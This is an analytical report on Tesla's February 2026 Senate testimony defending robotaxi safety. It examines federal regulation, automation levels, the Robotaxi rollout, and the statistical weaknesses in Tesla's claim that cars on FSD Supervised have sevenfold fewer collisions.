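# Tesla's defence of robotaxi safety before the US Senate Commerce Committee, February 2026

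## The hearing and the two Tesla systems under discussion

On 4 February 2026 the US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation held a hearing on self-driving cars. Tesla and Waymo, which both carry paying passengers in such cars, sent executives. Tesla is the electric car maker run by Elon Musk. Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Tesla's witness, Lars Moravy, argued that automated driving offers the best chance of cutting the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads. He also defended Tesla's reliance on cameras and asked Congress for one set of national rules. Tesla sells car owners a driving system that a human must watch at all times, and it runs a taxi service on a related system designed to work without a driver. Evidence about one system does not necessarily apply to the other.

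### Purpose and witnesses

The hearing was titled "Hit the Road, Mac: The Future of Self-Driving Cars". Its chairman, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, explained its purpose in the Senate Commerce Committee's notice, *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026), blaming "a confusing mix of federal and state laws" for keeping safer vehicles off the market. The partial transcript *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel* (2026) shows Cruz pointing out during questioning that companies can run driverless cars commercially in Texas, Arizona and California, while New York, Massachusetts and Vermont require a driver in the car.

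"Surface reauthorization is the moment for Congress to act," Cruz said in his opening statement, reproduced in Hearing Database's *Hearings to examine the future of self-driving cars* (2026). He was referring to the surface transportation bill that Congress passes every few years to renew federal spending on roads and transit, which was next due in 2026. A House bill, H.R. 4661, would have let more driverless cars onto public roads and overridden state laws that require a driver in commercial vehicles. It had no Senate counterpart on the morning of the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *AV Industry Boosts Lobbying While Congress Drafts Highway Bill* (2026).

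Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, also wanted the transportation bill passed but doubted that rules for self-driving cars belonged in it. Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, however, called for a bipartisan section on automated vehicles in the bill. *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*, a summary by the transport research organisation Eno Center for Transportation, describes support for the industry from both parties, along with shared worries about jobs, privacy, cybersecurity and a smaller federal workforce.

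Four witnesses testified. Three were from the industry: Moravy; Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer; and Jeff Farrah, chief executive of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group. Farrah's written statement, *Testimony of Jeff Farrah* (2026), urged the committee to use the transportation bill to create a full federal framework. The fourth witness, Bryant Walker Smith, teaches law at the University of South Carolina and had been vice-chair of a federal advisory committee on new transport technology. He favoured federal leadership but warned against stripping states and cities of their powers.

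Moravy is Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, and his job covers the design and manufacture of the cars. According to *Testimony of Lars Moravy* (Moravy, 2026), he joined the company in 2010 and leads more than 6,000 engineers, technicians and analysts. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, did not testify. Peña, by contrast, sits on the three-person board that must approve every Waymo software update and every expansion of its service. *Written Testimony* (Peña, 2026) describes over several paragraphs how that board decides whether a car is ready to drive alone. Moravy's written statement has no comparable account of Tesla's decisions.

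### What the federal regulator does

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal regulator of vehicle safety. It writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set design and performance rules for parts such as brakes, doors and seat belts. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against these standards, so NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale. After that, its main power is to investigate defects, which can lead to a recall. NHTSA has no standard written specifically for automated driving, and Cruz made this gap central to his case for legislation.

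States handle most of the rest. They license drivers and regulate how people operate vehicles, and Smith (2026), in *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, stressed that they are also the ones who can order an unsafe vehicle or driver off the road. Automation blurs this division. Worn-out tyres are a maintenance problem and do not make a car defective under federal law. But Smith argued that an automated driving system could itself be defective if it switches on in a car that nobody should be driving, and the problem would then fall to NHTSA. On this reasoning, the agency's workload grows with every automated car, even if Congress passes no new law.

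Cantwell doubted that NHTSA could handle this responsibility. In *Sen. Cantwell Opening Statement*, Cantwell (2026) said that the agency had lost 25 per cent of its employees to the Trump administration's staffing cuts, that its Office of Automation had four people at one point in 2025, and that it opened 41 per cent fewer recall investigations that year than in 2024. Her staffing figure may have been low. In a question to the nominee for NHTSA administrator the previous summer, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025), she wrote that 27.8 per cent of staff had already left through a resignation programme. Congress passed the law underlying the existing rules in 1966, and Cantwell agreed with Cruz that the technology needs a new approach, provided that it is overseen by officials who understand it.

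Much of what outsiders know about crashes involving these cars comes from crash reports required by NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order. Companies must report certain crashes if a driver assistance or automated driving system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. For driver assistance, they must report serious crashes, such as those involving a death, an injury that needs hospital treatment, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving, the order also covers crashes that only damage property.

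The order does not require companies to report how many miles they drive, so anyone who wants a crash rate must get the mileage elsewhere, usually from the company itself. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had a bill to require this reporting, the AV Safety Data Act. CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars* describes it as requiring data on miles travelled, injuries and unplanned stops. Waymo asked Congress for a national repository of crash and mileage data.

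### Level 2, Level 4 and Full Self-Driving

The industry sorts driving automation on a scale published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. It runs from Level 0, where the human does everything, to Level 5, where the machine can drive anywhere a person could. The level depends on who performs the "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, braking and accelerating as well as watching the road and responding to what happens there.

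At Level 2, which is driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed, but the human must still watch the road as part of the driving task. At Level 3, the human may stop watching but must take over on request. At Level 4, the system does the whole task, including bringing the car to a safe state when something goes wrong. It does this only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, areas, weather and other conditions for which its makers designed it. Only Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems, as Farrah noted in testimony to the House in 2023.

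The difference matters legally because a drunk person in the back of a Level 4 taxi is only a passenger. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico read out a warning from Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, about people who drink and then rely on a hands-free mode. Morrison said that, with very rare exceptions, the systems on sale to the public are driver assistance, and a person who uses one after drinking too much is a drunk driver.

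Tesla has a product on each side of this line, and both carry the name Full Self-Driving.

FSD Supervised is the Level 2 product, which Tesla sells to car owners. At the end of 2025, Tesla counted 1.1 million active subscriptions, a figure that included customers who had paid once up front. In its *Q4 and FY 2025 Update* (2026) to investors, Tesla added a footnote to the name: "Active driver supervision required; does not make the vehicle autonomous."

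FSD Unsupervised is the software for Robotaxi, Tesla's ride service. Moravy classed it as Level 4 and wrote that it performs the entire driving task without "an active and attentive human driver". He also called it "an evolution" of the supervised product, trained on over 6.5 billion miles of real-world driving. Tesla's case relies heavily on the two systems' shared origin and data. For example, the collision statistics in Moravy's statement all come from cars running FSD Supervised with a human ready to take over.

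Elsewhere in the statement, he said Tesla was creating vehicles that drive "under all roadway and environmental conditions" without needing human intervention. This describes Level 5 automation, which no Tesla on the road in February 2026 had reached.

### The Robotaxi service in early February 2026

Tesla launched its Robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about ten Model Y cars. A Tesla employee, called a safety monitor, sat in the front passenger seat of each car and could intervene. In December, the company tested cars with nobody inside. It gave its first customer rides without a monitor on 22 January 2026, thirteen days before the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Claims Journal's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reported that Elluswamy wrote that day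 that only "a few" cars in the fleet would run without monitors at first, with the share rising over time.

Tesla also offered rides in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its January update lists the status there as "Safety Driver", compared with "Ramping Unsupervised" for Austin. Tesla specified in a footnote to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) that its Bay Area operations use FSD Supervised, under the kind of state permit that chauffeured car services hold. So a Bay Area customer was riding in a Level 2 car with a professional driver. Tesla's software was on the road in four arrangements at the time of the hearing.

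| Where | Software | Human responsible in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' own cars | FSD Supervised (Level 2) | The owner or other driver, at the wheel |
| Bay Area rides | FSD Supervised (Level 2) | A safety driver, at the wheel |
| Austin, most cars | FSD Unsupervised (Level 4 by Tesla's account) | A safety monitor, in the front passenger seat |
| Austin, "a few" cars from 22 January | FSD Unsupervised (Level 4 by Tesla's account) | None |

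On 28 January Musk told investors that Tesla was operating 500 robotaxis across the two regions, though Fortune (2026) noted that the number of rides without a safety driver was unclear. Independent trackers had counted 32 cars in Austin in December, and by 16 February the count was about 42, according to the electric vehicle news site Electrek. If both Musk's total and the Austin count are right, more than nine in ten of the 500 were Bay Area cars with a person driving or ready to drive. Musk had forecast a much larger Austin fleet. In May 2025 he expected about 1,000 cars there "within a few months" of the launch, according to InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Promised 1,000 Texas Robotaxis Last Year. It’s Nowhere Near That* (2026), and in October he was still predicting 500 or more by the end of the year.

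Electrek reported in the same mid-February article that rides in the few cars without onboard monitors had disappeared from the public tracker, and that the Austin service as a whole was available less than 20 per cent of the time. At the end of March, Electrek (2026) described the cars without onboard monitors as still under remote supervision by Tesla.

Tesla's service area had grown much faster than its fleet. The company began with about 20 square miles of Austin and had expanded in steps to roughly 245 by 31 March, the nearest date for which Electrek gives a total. It planned to open in seven more metropolitan areas, including Dallas, Phoenix and Miami, in the first half of 2026.

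By 28 January, customers had paid for more than 600,000 miles of Robotaxi travel, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q4 Earnings* (2026). Tesla had started offering rides without a monitor six days earlier, in a few cars, so an employee was on board for nearly all of those miles.

Waymo's operation was much larger. Peña told the senators that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles on public roads with no human behind the wheel and were providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. When Senator John Curtis of Utah asked about Los Angeles, Peña put the fleet there at a few hundred cars. Waymo's driverless mileage was over 300 times the paid mileage Tesla's Robotaxi had driven in seven months, including monitored rides. Senators therefore had a large driverless record to examine from Waymo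 and almost none from Tesla, though these figures don't show which company's cars are safer per mile.

### Why both companies were under pressure

Waymo's record had also got it into trouble. In Austin, its cars had repeatedly driven past school buses stopped to load or unload children, and the violations continued after the company issued a software update in November 2025. Then, in Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car struck a child near her elementary school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said she had run out from behind another vehicle. Shepardson reported for Reuters on the eve of the hearing that federal agencies had opened investigations into both matters. Cruz, who broadly supported the industry, told CBS News that the school bus incidents were "obviously unacceptable".

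Tesla's difficulties went back to Autopilot, its older driver assistance system. Cantwell cited a 2024 NHTSA report that linked Autopilot to hundreds of crashes, at least 13 of them fatal, and named Jeffrey Nissen, a motorcyclist from her state whom a Tesla had killed in April 2024. Robotaxi had 14 crashes in Austin between its launch and the end of January, according to Fortune (2026). Tesla also had commercial reasons to want a friendly hearing. Its car deliveries had fallen 9 per cent in 2025, and a week before Moravy testified, Musk had announced the end of the Model S and Model X, explaining that Tesla was moving to a future based on autonomy.

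The day before the hearing, Markey wrote to seven companies to ask about the remote workers who help their cars when they run into difficulty. Some of Waymo's turned out to be in the Philippines. Both Tesla and Waymo therefore faced hard questions. Molla, in *Tesla falls after senators voice skepticism about FSD and lack of lidar*, judged that Tesla drew more criticism than Waymo, although many senators on the committee were enthusiastic about the technology.

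## Tesla's argument that automated driving is safer than human driving

Moravy argued for automated driving by comparing it with human driving. His written statement and his testimony to the senators, recorded in *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel*, contain four premises and a conclusion, though he never set them out step by step.

| Step | Written statement | Spoken opening and reply to Cruz |
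|---|---|---|
| 1. Human behaviour causes most serious crashes | Yes: human error is "the leading cause of traffic fatalities" | Yes, but weaker: "one of the leading causes of accidents" |
| 2. A computer does not get tired or distracted | Implied: automation can eliminate crashes that come from "high-risk human behavior" | Yes: it "doesn't sleep, doesn't blink, and doesn't get tired" |
| 3. Cars using FSD Supervised already crash less | Yes, with collision figures and an insurer's discount | No |
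| 4. Driverless cars built on the same software will do better still | Yes: they "will only further" these statistics | No |
| 5. So wider use of automated driving will save lives | Yes | Yes: it is "the next big jump" in cutting deaths |

His opening statement left out the two premises about Tesla's own cars, so senators heard a general argument that Waymo could have made equally well. The claim that cars on FSD Supervised travel about seven times as far between major collisions as the US average appeared only in the written text.

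The argument depends on that claim because, even if people cause most crashes and computers never tire, a particular computer may not drive better than a person. The first two premises show only that driving could be safer, and how much safer depends on what "human error" means.

### What the 94 per cent figure measures

The Senate Commerce Committee's notice of the hearing included a statistic that often accompanies the first premise: "Approximately 94 percent of all traffic crashes are attributed to human error." Teslarati's *Tesla exec pleads for federal framework of autonomy to U.S. Senate Committee* reported that Moravy cited it too, but did not quote him. The figure is not in his written statement, his spoken opening or any answer he gave in the first hour and a quarter of the hearing. Teslarati may have taken it from the committee's notice, so without a quotation it is safer not to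 attribute it to Moravy.

The number comes from a federal survey of crashes involving cars and other light vehicles between 2005 and 2007. Investigators collected information at the scene of 5,470 crashes, which NHTSA weighted to represent the whole country, according to its *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015). For each crash they named one "critical reason", the last event in the chain that led to it. They assigned it to a driver in 94 per cent of crashes, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Traffic Safety Facts 2015* (2015), a reprint of the agency's summary. Vehicle faults and the environment, such as slick roads or bad weather, accounted for about 2 per cent each.

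The last event before a crash is only part of its cause. If a driver kills a pedestrian on a fast, unlit road with no crossing, the critical reason would probably be the driver's failure to see the pedestrian, though street lights or a lower speed limit might have prevented the death. NHTSA warned in the same summary, in a passage that Streetsblog USA (2020) reprinted, that the critical reason should not be read as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. The agency then ignored its own warning by stating on a web page that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error", as quoted by Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents. The survey also ended in 2007, the year the first iPhone went on sale, so it can't measure the phone use that Moravy blamed for recent deaths.

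His own statistic on inattention is much smaller. He wrote that 3,908 people died in 2023 in crashes involving distracted or drowsy drivers, just under a tenth of the 40,901 road deaths Farrah gave for that year. The official count is almost certainly too low, since surviving drivers often don't admit to looking at a phone and police can't always tell what a dead driver was doing, as Streetsblog USA's *Smartphones Distract Drivers Behind the Wheel* (2023) explains. But even if the true number were three times as high, it would be less than 30 per cent of deaths.

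Alcohol, drugs and speeding appear to matter more. A statement calling for more traffic enforcement on the Senate Commerce Committee's website says a third of deaths occur in crashes involving an impaired driver and 30 per cent in crashes involving a speeding driver. These groups overlap. Farrah also cited a NHTSA study in which over 55 per cent of the people injured or killed tested positive for alcohol or another drug, although a positive test doesn't show that the substance caused the crash.

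So the first premise is sound if it means only that human behaviour contributes to most serious crashes. Drunk driving, which Cruz used in his opening, may be Tesla's best example, though only the driverless system could replace a drunk driver.

### The errors a machine makes

*Tesla, Waymo defend autonomous vehicle safety as Congress weighs federal standards* (Madden, 2026) also quotes Moravy's line about a computer that doesn't sleep, blink or tire. Cruz advised him not to describe his product with "the litany from the Terminator". Moravy's description is true of computers, but it covers only some of the causes of crashes.

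The 2005–2007 survey gives a rough idea of the rest. Where investigators assigned the critical reason to a driver, NHTSA classed 41 per cent of the errors as recognition errors, such as not noticing another car. Another 33 per cent were decision errors, such as misjudging a gap, and 11 per cent were performance errors, meaning poor handling of the car. An automated system also has to recognise, decide and steer. It won't be distracted by a text message, but it may miss a cyclist if its software misreads the scene. Cantwell described such a crash at the hearing, saying that Autopilot had failed to recognise Jeffrey Nissen's stopped motorcycle.

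Suppose, for illustration, that 94 of every 100 crashes end with a driver's mistake, and that software would prevent 80 of those but cause 30 new ones that a person would have avoided. The total would fall by half, to 50, which is a large gain but far less than 94 per cent. If the software caused 90 new crashes instead, the total would rise to 110. The survey can't show which outcome is more likely, because investigators looked only at crashes that happened and not at the far more numerous occasions when a human driver avoided one.

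Automated cars running the same software can also all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas one driver's tiredness does not make other drivers err. In December 2025 a power cut disabled traffic signals in part of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars added to the gridlock because they sent more requests for help than its remote staff could answer. Smith (2026), in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, pointed out that a federal advisory committee had warned of this problem a year earlier. Waymo had designed for the failure of individual signals but had not considered a wider outage. This was a traffic jam, not a crash, but no amount of alertness would have prevented it. Shared software also has an advantage, because one correction can reach every car.

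Waymo's crash record is substantial evidence that automated driving can be safer than human driving, even though machines make errors of their own. Peña told the senators that over its first 127 million driverless miles, Waymo's system was ten times less likely than human drivers in the same cities to be in a crash causing serious injury or worse. Cruz cited a report that the Waymo car in the Santa Monica crash had slowed quickly from 17 to 6 miles per hour. Peña replied that it had responded faster than an attentive human would have, though that comparison relies on Waymo's own simulation of a human driver.

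That evidence is about Waymo, however, and Tesla's driverless software had a much shorter and less favourable record. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reported an estimate by Electrek that the Robotaxi fleet was crashing once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as human drivers. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 14 crashes. Even so, neither company's computers can fall asleep, so that advantage can't explain why one fleet might be safe and the other not.

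### Safer roads without driverless cars

Smith accepted that American roads are dangerous but disputed the conclusion drawn from this. He told the committee that the United States is twice as dangerous per mile driven as Canada and Australia, and that as a resident of South Carolina, he was ten times more likely to die in a crash than his friends in the United Kingdom. "I can’t yet hail a robotaxi in Toronto or Sydney or London," he wrote. "But I can cross the street." All three countries also have human drivers.

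The comparison with Britain is less exact than the other two because it compares one state with a whole country. It also appears to count deaths per person, which would partly reflect how much more Americans drive. The per-mile comparison with Canada avoids this second problem and is enough for Smith's purpose. If American roads were as safe per mile as Canada's, nearly 20,000 fewer people would die each year, even with no driverless cars. Canadians presumably also text, misjudge gaps and fall asleep, so the number of deaths from such mistakes must also depend on other things, such as road design, speed and law enforcement.

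Later in the hearing, Moravy in effect gave Tesla's reply. He credited NHTSA and the car industry with reducing road deaths since the 1970s, but said the number had been "pretty flat" for the last 20 years, at about 40,000 a year. He had worked on crash structures, airbags and seat belts, and had no doubt that autonomous driving would bring the next large drop in deaths. When Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming asked why progress had stalled, he blamed smartphones, according to the Eno Center for Transportation.

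In his written statement, Moravy said that deaths and injuries rose in 2020 and 2021 "after 30 years of steady reduction". This is hard to reconcile with 20 flat years, unless he meant the rate in one place and the total in the other. According to Farrah's figures, annual deaths stayed at or below 40,000 from 2008 to 2020, rose above that level in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and fell to just over 39,000 in 2024. Moravy was therefore right that the country had made little lasting progress.

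But the plateau is weak evidence that other measures have run out. Drivers in other wealthy countries bought smartphones too, and Smith said those countries had cut road deaths during the same 15 years in which American deaths rose. Three weeks before the Senate hearing, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told a House subcommittee that road deaths were a public health crisis with solutions "readily available" (Brooks, 2026, *Center for Auto Safety testimony*). Cantwell gave the example of automatic emergency braking, which works in cars with human drivers and which she said had reduced injuries from rear collisions by 60 per cent.

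A better reply for Tesla would be that Americans have had these alternatives for years and have not used them enough to match Canada. People might choose a safer car or taxi even where they would vote against lower speed limits. That would be a good reason to want automated driving as well as the older measures, and Smith wanted both. He wrote that people should be "concerned about automated driving but terrified about conventional driving". He also noted that vehicles stay on the road for decades, so even an excellent system would take a long time to replace most human driving.

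### Why Smith would judge the company

Smith's comparison does not show how to tell whether a particular automated car is safe. Establishing this directly takes "literally millions of miles" of real driving, he wrote in his follow-up answers, and regulators have to make decisions before those miles have been driven. He proposed that they assess the company in the meantime. In his view, no car is really driverless, because the company drives it through its software and remote assistants. For him, a trustworthy company explains what it is doing, why it believes this is reasonably safe and why the public can believe it, and it admits and corrects its failures.

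He gave two examples of companies falling short. In 2023 a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise showed regulators video of the first collision but didn't mention the dragging. It later paid a criminal fine, and it no longer operates robotaxis.

Smith's other example was Tesla. In Florida in 2019, a driver relying on the company's driver assistance system went through a stop sign and hit two people, killing one of them. Tesla insisted for years that it did not have key data about the crash. After an independent expert recovered the data from a module in the car, Tesla acknowledged that it also had a copy on its servers. This history is relevant to how far safety statistics that Tesla compiles itself, including Moravy's collision figures, can be trusted. It doesn't show that FSD is unsafe, since the crash involved older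 software.

Trustworthiness is only a proxy for safety, since a company's candour doesn't determine how good its system is. Once a company has a long driverless record that outsiders can check, that record should count for more than its trustworthiness. Tesla had almost no such record in February 2026, so Smith's test is more relevant to it than to Waymo.

### The Lemonade discount

Moravy's one piece of evidence from outside Tesla came from the insurer Lemonade, which announced in January 2026 that it was cutting its per-mile rates for Teslas by about 50 per cent when FSD is engaged. Moravy called this "an independent validation" of the safety benefits of autonomous driving and wrote that Lemonade had relied on data, not "projections or theory". His only reference was a Reuters article published two weeks before the hearing. Cruz also mentioned the discount in his opening, but conceded that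 only some insurers were responding this way.

The discount applies only to the mileage charge. A customer who used FSD for half of their driving would save about a quarter of that charge.

An insurer's price deserves some weight, and more than praise from someone with nothing at stake, because the insurer loses money if it is wrong. If cars on FSD crashed as often and as expensively as other cars, Lemonade would be charging half of what it needed for those miles. But the price is a projection, because the insurer sets it before the claims arrive, and a company may accept a loss for a while to attract customers.

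More fundamentally, an insurer can offer a lower rate for FSD miles without knowing why they cost less in claims. If motorway miles produced half the claims of city miles whoever was driving, and owners used FSD only on motorways, an insurer could sensibly halve the rate for FSD miles even if the software made no difference to safety. Measuring FSD's contribution would require comparing similar drivers on similar roads with the system on and off. Moravy did not mention such a comparison, nor did he say how many miles Lemonade had examined or where its data came from. If the data came from Tesla, the validation would be less independent than he suggested.

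He also described the discount as reflecting lower risk "during autonomous operation". But Lemonade's customers were using FSD Supervised, so the insurer was pricing the software and an attentive human driver together. The discount can't show how safe the software would be without the driver. It also doesn't distinguish many small repair bills from a few serious injuries, so it is weak evidence about deaths, the subject of Moravy's argument.

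Farrah's testimony included a study of actual insurance claims, which are more informative than Lemonade's discount because the discount relied on a prediction of future claims. The reinsurer Swiss Re, which insures other insurance companies, analysed 3.8 million miles driven by Waymo's autonomous cars and found 76 per cent fewer property damage claims than for human drivers. That distance is far too short to measure deaths, and the result does not show how safe Tesla's software is.

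## The miles-per-collision figures and how they were calculated

Tesla's main evidence that its software already makes driving safer is a comparison of how far cars travel between collisions. Moravy gave the Senate these figures, and the ratios can be calculated from them.

| Type of collision | Miles per collision, FSD Supervised engaged | Miles per collision, US average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
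| Major | 5.1 million | 699,000 | 7.3 |
| Minor | 1.5 million | 229,000 | 6.6 |

He called this a "seven-fold improvement in real-world performance". His only source was the Vehicle Safety Report on Tesla's own website.

Tesla's figure of 5.1 million miles per major collision came from 715 crashes over about 3.6 billion miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). With that many crashes, chance would rarely move the figure by more than about 7 per cent. If the sevenfold claim is badly wrong, Tesla must have compared unlike things or missed some crashes.

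### What Tesla counts as a collision

Tesla's cars detect crashes with their own sensors and report them automatically. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence the company prepared for European regulators, defines a major collision as one in which an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. In a minor collision, no such restraint deploys, but the car's speed changes by at least 8 kilometres per hour (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. A gentle scrape in a car park would count as neither.

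Tesla attributes a collision to FSD Supervised if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it. The company then divides the miles driven on the system by the number of these collisions. It includes crashes that were another driver's fault. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, called this good practice in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, an otherwise hostile review.

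### Where the US average comes from

The US average is harder to calculate because Tesla doesn't receive crash data from other manufacturers' cars. Tesla took the Federal Highway Administration's total for miles driven by all vehicles and divided it by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes covered by NHTSA's Crash Investigation Sampling System, a sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. In the February 2026 edition of its safety report, Tesla divided about 3.3 trillion miles by nearly 5 million vehicles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

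Tesla rejected a broader federal sample of police-reported crashes because about 72 per cent of them in 2023 involved only property damage. It also rejected the federal count of fatal crashes nationwide as too narrow. It judged tow-away crashes the closest match to its own major collisions.

Tesla derived the US average for minor collisions from the average for major ones, not from national data on minor collisions. It assumed that all American vehicles have the same ratio of minor to major collisions as its manually driven cars. The European evidence implies about 38,600 minor and 12,700 major collisions among manually driven Teslas with modern safety features in the first ten months of 2025, or roughly three to one. Dividing 699,000 by that ratio gives 229,000. Moravy's second comparison is therefore not independent support for his first, because any error in the US average for major collisions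 carries over to the average for minor ones.

### Airbag crashes compared with tow-away crashes

A crash can bend a wheel or break a radiator, leaving a car in need of a tow, without setting off an airbag. Tesla doesn't count such a crash as a major collision for a car on FSD Supervised, but the US average includes it. Tesla's description of its method suggests that the average also counts every vehicle involved in a tow-away crash, so a car that was driven away could count because the other car needed a tow. Both differences make ordinary drivers appear to have major collisions more often than they would under the definition Tesla uses for FSD Supervised.

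Koopman pointed out the tow-away problem in November 2025 and saw no sign that Tesla had corrected for it. Reuters quantified the problem in an investigation published on 28 May 2026. It asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method and commissioned an analysis from Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute. Two other researchers checked his calculations. The federal data that Tesla used also record whether airbags deployed, so Benedetti could count only airbag crashes on both sides of the comparison.

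Benedetti also examined an older, bolder claim. In July 2025 Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, had said that a car on FSD was ten times safer, using figures that combined FSD with Autopilot. Drivers use Autopilot mainly on highways, where crashes are rarer, so including it raised the number. When Benedetti counted only airbag crashes for both Teslas and other vehicles, he found that Teslas on either system went about three times as far between crashes, not ten. Tesla removed the Autopilot miles in November but kept comparing airbag crashes with tow-aways. Musk then showed shareholders a chart labelled "85% less crashes", which is the sevenfold figure expressed as a percentage.

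Dividing Moravy's ratio of 7.3 by three gives about 2.4. This is equivalent to the average American vehicle going about 2.1 million miles between airbag crashes, not 699,000. The ratio for minor collisions falls from 6.6 to about 2.2 because Tesla derived its average from the same tow-away data. These figures are approximate because Benedetti's calculation was for the earlier claim, but the mismatch he corrected is also in the figures Moravy gave the Senate.

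Tesla has some evidence against so large a correction. Its report includes figures for manually driven Teslas without active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. These are mostly early Model S and Model X cars, closer in age to the average American vehicle. They had 250 major collisions over about 214 million miles, or one every 855,000 miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada. Compared with these cars, counting airbag crashes on both sides, FSD Supervised would be about six times better. But a small group of early Teslas does not represent the country's vehicles well. Koopman noted that away from highways they went 776,000 miles between major collisions, while Tesla's US average was 505,000. Benedetti's estimate deserves more weight because it uses data on vehicles of all makes.

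### New cars compared with old ones

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, according to S&P Global Mobility figures cited by Reuters. Koopman told Reuters that any new car is "dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car". Almost all manufacturers have added automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings to their newer cars. If a Tesla on FSD Supervised avoids a crash that its emergency brake would have prevented anyway, Tesla credits FSD in its comparison with the US average.

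The obvious remedy is to compare Teslas with Teslas, which Tesla calls "the most direct and statistically valid comparison setup" in its safety report. In the February 2026 edition, cars on FSD Supervised went 5.3 million miles between major collisions, again about 2.4 times the figure for manually driven Teslas with active safety features, which went 2.2 million.

Tesla had published figures for manually driven cars by November 2025, so Moravy could have told senators that owners had fewer than half as many major collisions per mile with the system on as with it off. That claim would still have been striking, and far easier to defend than the one he made.

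Both methods give 2.4 partly by chance. Together they imply that a fairly new Tesla, driven manually, goes only slightly further between airbag crashes than the average American vehicle, which is surprising if new cars are much safer. Tesla owners may do more of their driving on busy streets, or the threefold correction may be somewhat too large.

### Highways and easier driving

Owners use FSD Supervised disproportionately on highways, where crashes are much less frequent per mile. This weakens even comparisons between Teslas, and could also explain Lemonade's discount. Tesla gave European regulators a breakdown by road type for North America from January to October 2025. The manually driven cars in this table all have active safety features.

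| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% |
| Arterial (main through road) | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% |
| Urban collector (busy town street) | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% |
| Local access (residential street) | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% |

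These figures can be used to adjust for road type. Cars on FSD Supervised had 382 major collisions over about 1.9 billion miles. At the rates in the table, manually driven Teslas would have had about 750 over the same distance and mix of roads, or 2.0 times as many. Without the adjustment the ratio is 2.5, so part of the apparent benefit came from more highway driving.

The best estimate from Tesla's published data is a twofold difference, well below sevenfold, and even that may be too high. Tesla acknowledged in the same document that it had not controlled for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that drivers may choose to use the system when these are favourable. It described its results as "observational associations", not causal estimates.

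Koopman gave sun glare as an example. FSD reportedly switches itself off in glare, which also makes it hard for people to see. The driver then handles some of the hardest and most dangerous miles, leaving the easier ones to the software. Any crash more than five seconds after FSD switches off does not count as an FSD crash.

The scope for this kind of selection is large. Koopman divided the 6.4 billion miles driven on FSD by the roughly 2.9 million American cars equipped for it, and got about 2,200 miles per car over the system's lifetime. Owners who pay for FSD may also drive more carefully than those who don't, or live in places with better roads. In the European comparison, the FSD group contains only cars with Hardware 4, Tesla's newer computer, but Tesla did not describe a similar restriction on the manually driven group. Some of the difference attributed to the software may therefore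 come from newer cars, even though both groups are Teslas.

Koopman concluded that a fair test might or might not find FSD more dangerous than driving without it. Bias could cancel the twofold difference, but only if the miles people chose to drive on FSD were about half as risky as other miles on the same type of road for reasons unrelated to the software, which nobody has shown.

### Crashes missing from Tesla's count

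Tesla uses a five-second window, while NHTSA's crash-reporting order uses 30 seconds. At 60 mph, a car travels 440 feet in five seconds and half a mile in 30.

If FSD steered into a closed lane at roadworks, and the driver took over and spent eight seconds trying to get back into traffic before hitting a barrier, Tesla would leave the crash out of the FSD total, although the software caused the emergency. Tesla says the five-second window gives drivers time to recognise a hazard and take control. Koopman replied that people faced with an unexpected danger can take much longer.

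A 30-second window has the opposite fault, because it would include crashes in which the driver had been in control for half a minute and then made an unrelated mistake. That suits a regulator looking for possible defects, who would rather examine too many crashes than too few, but it is less suitable for calculating a rate. Tesla could show how much the choice matters by publishing results for five, ten and 30 seconds.

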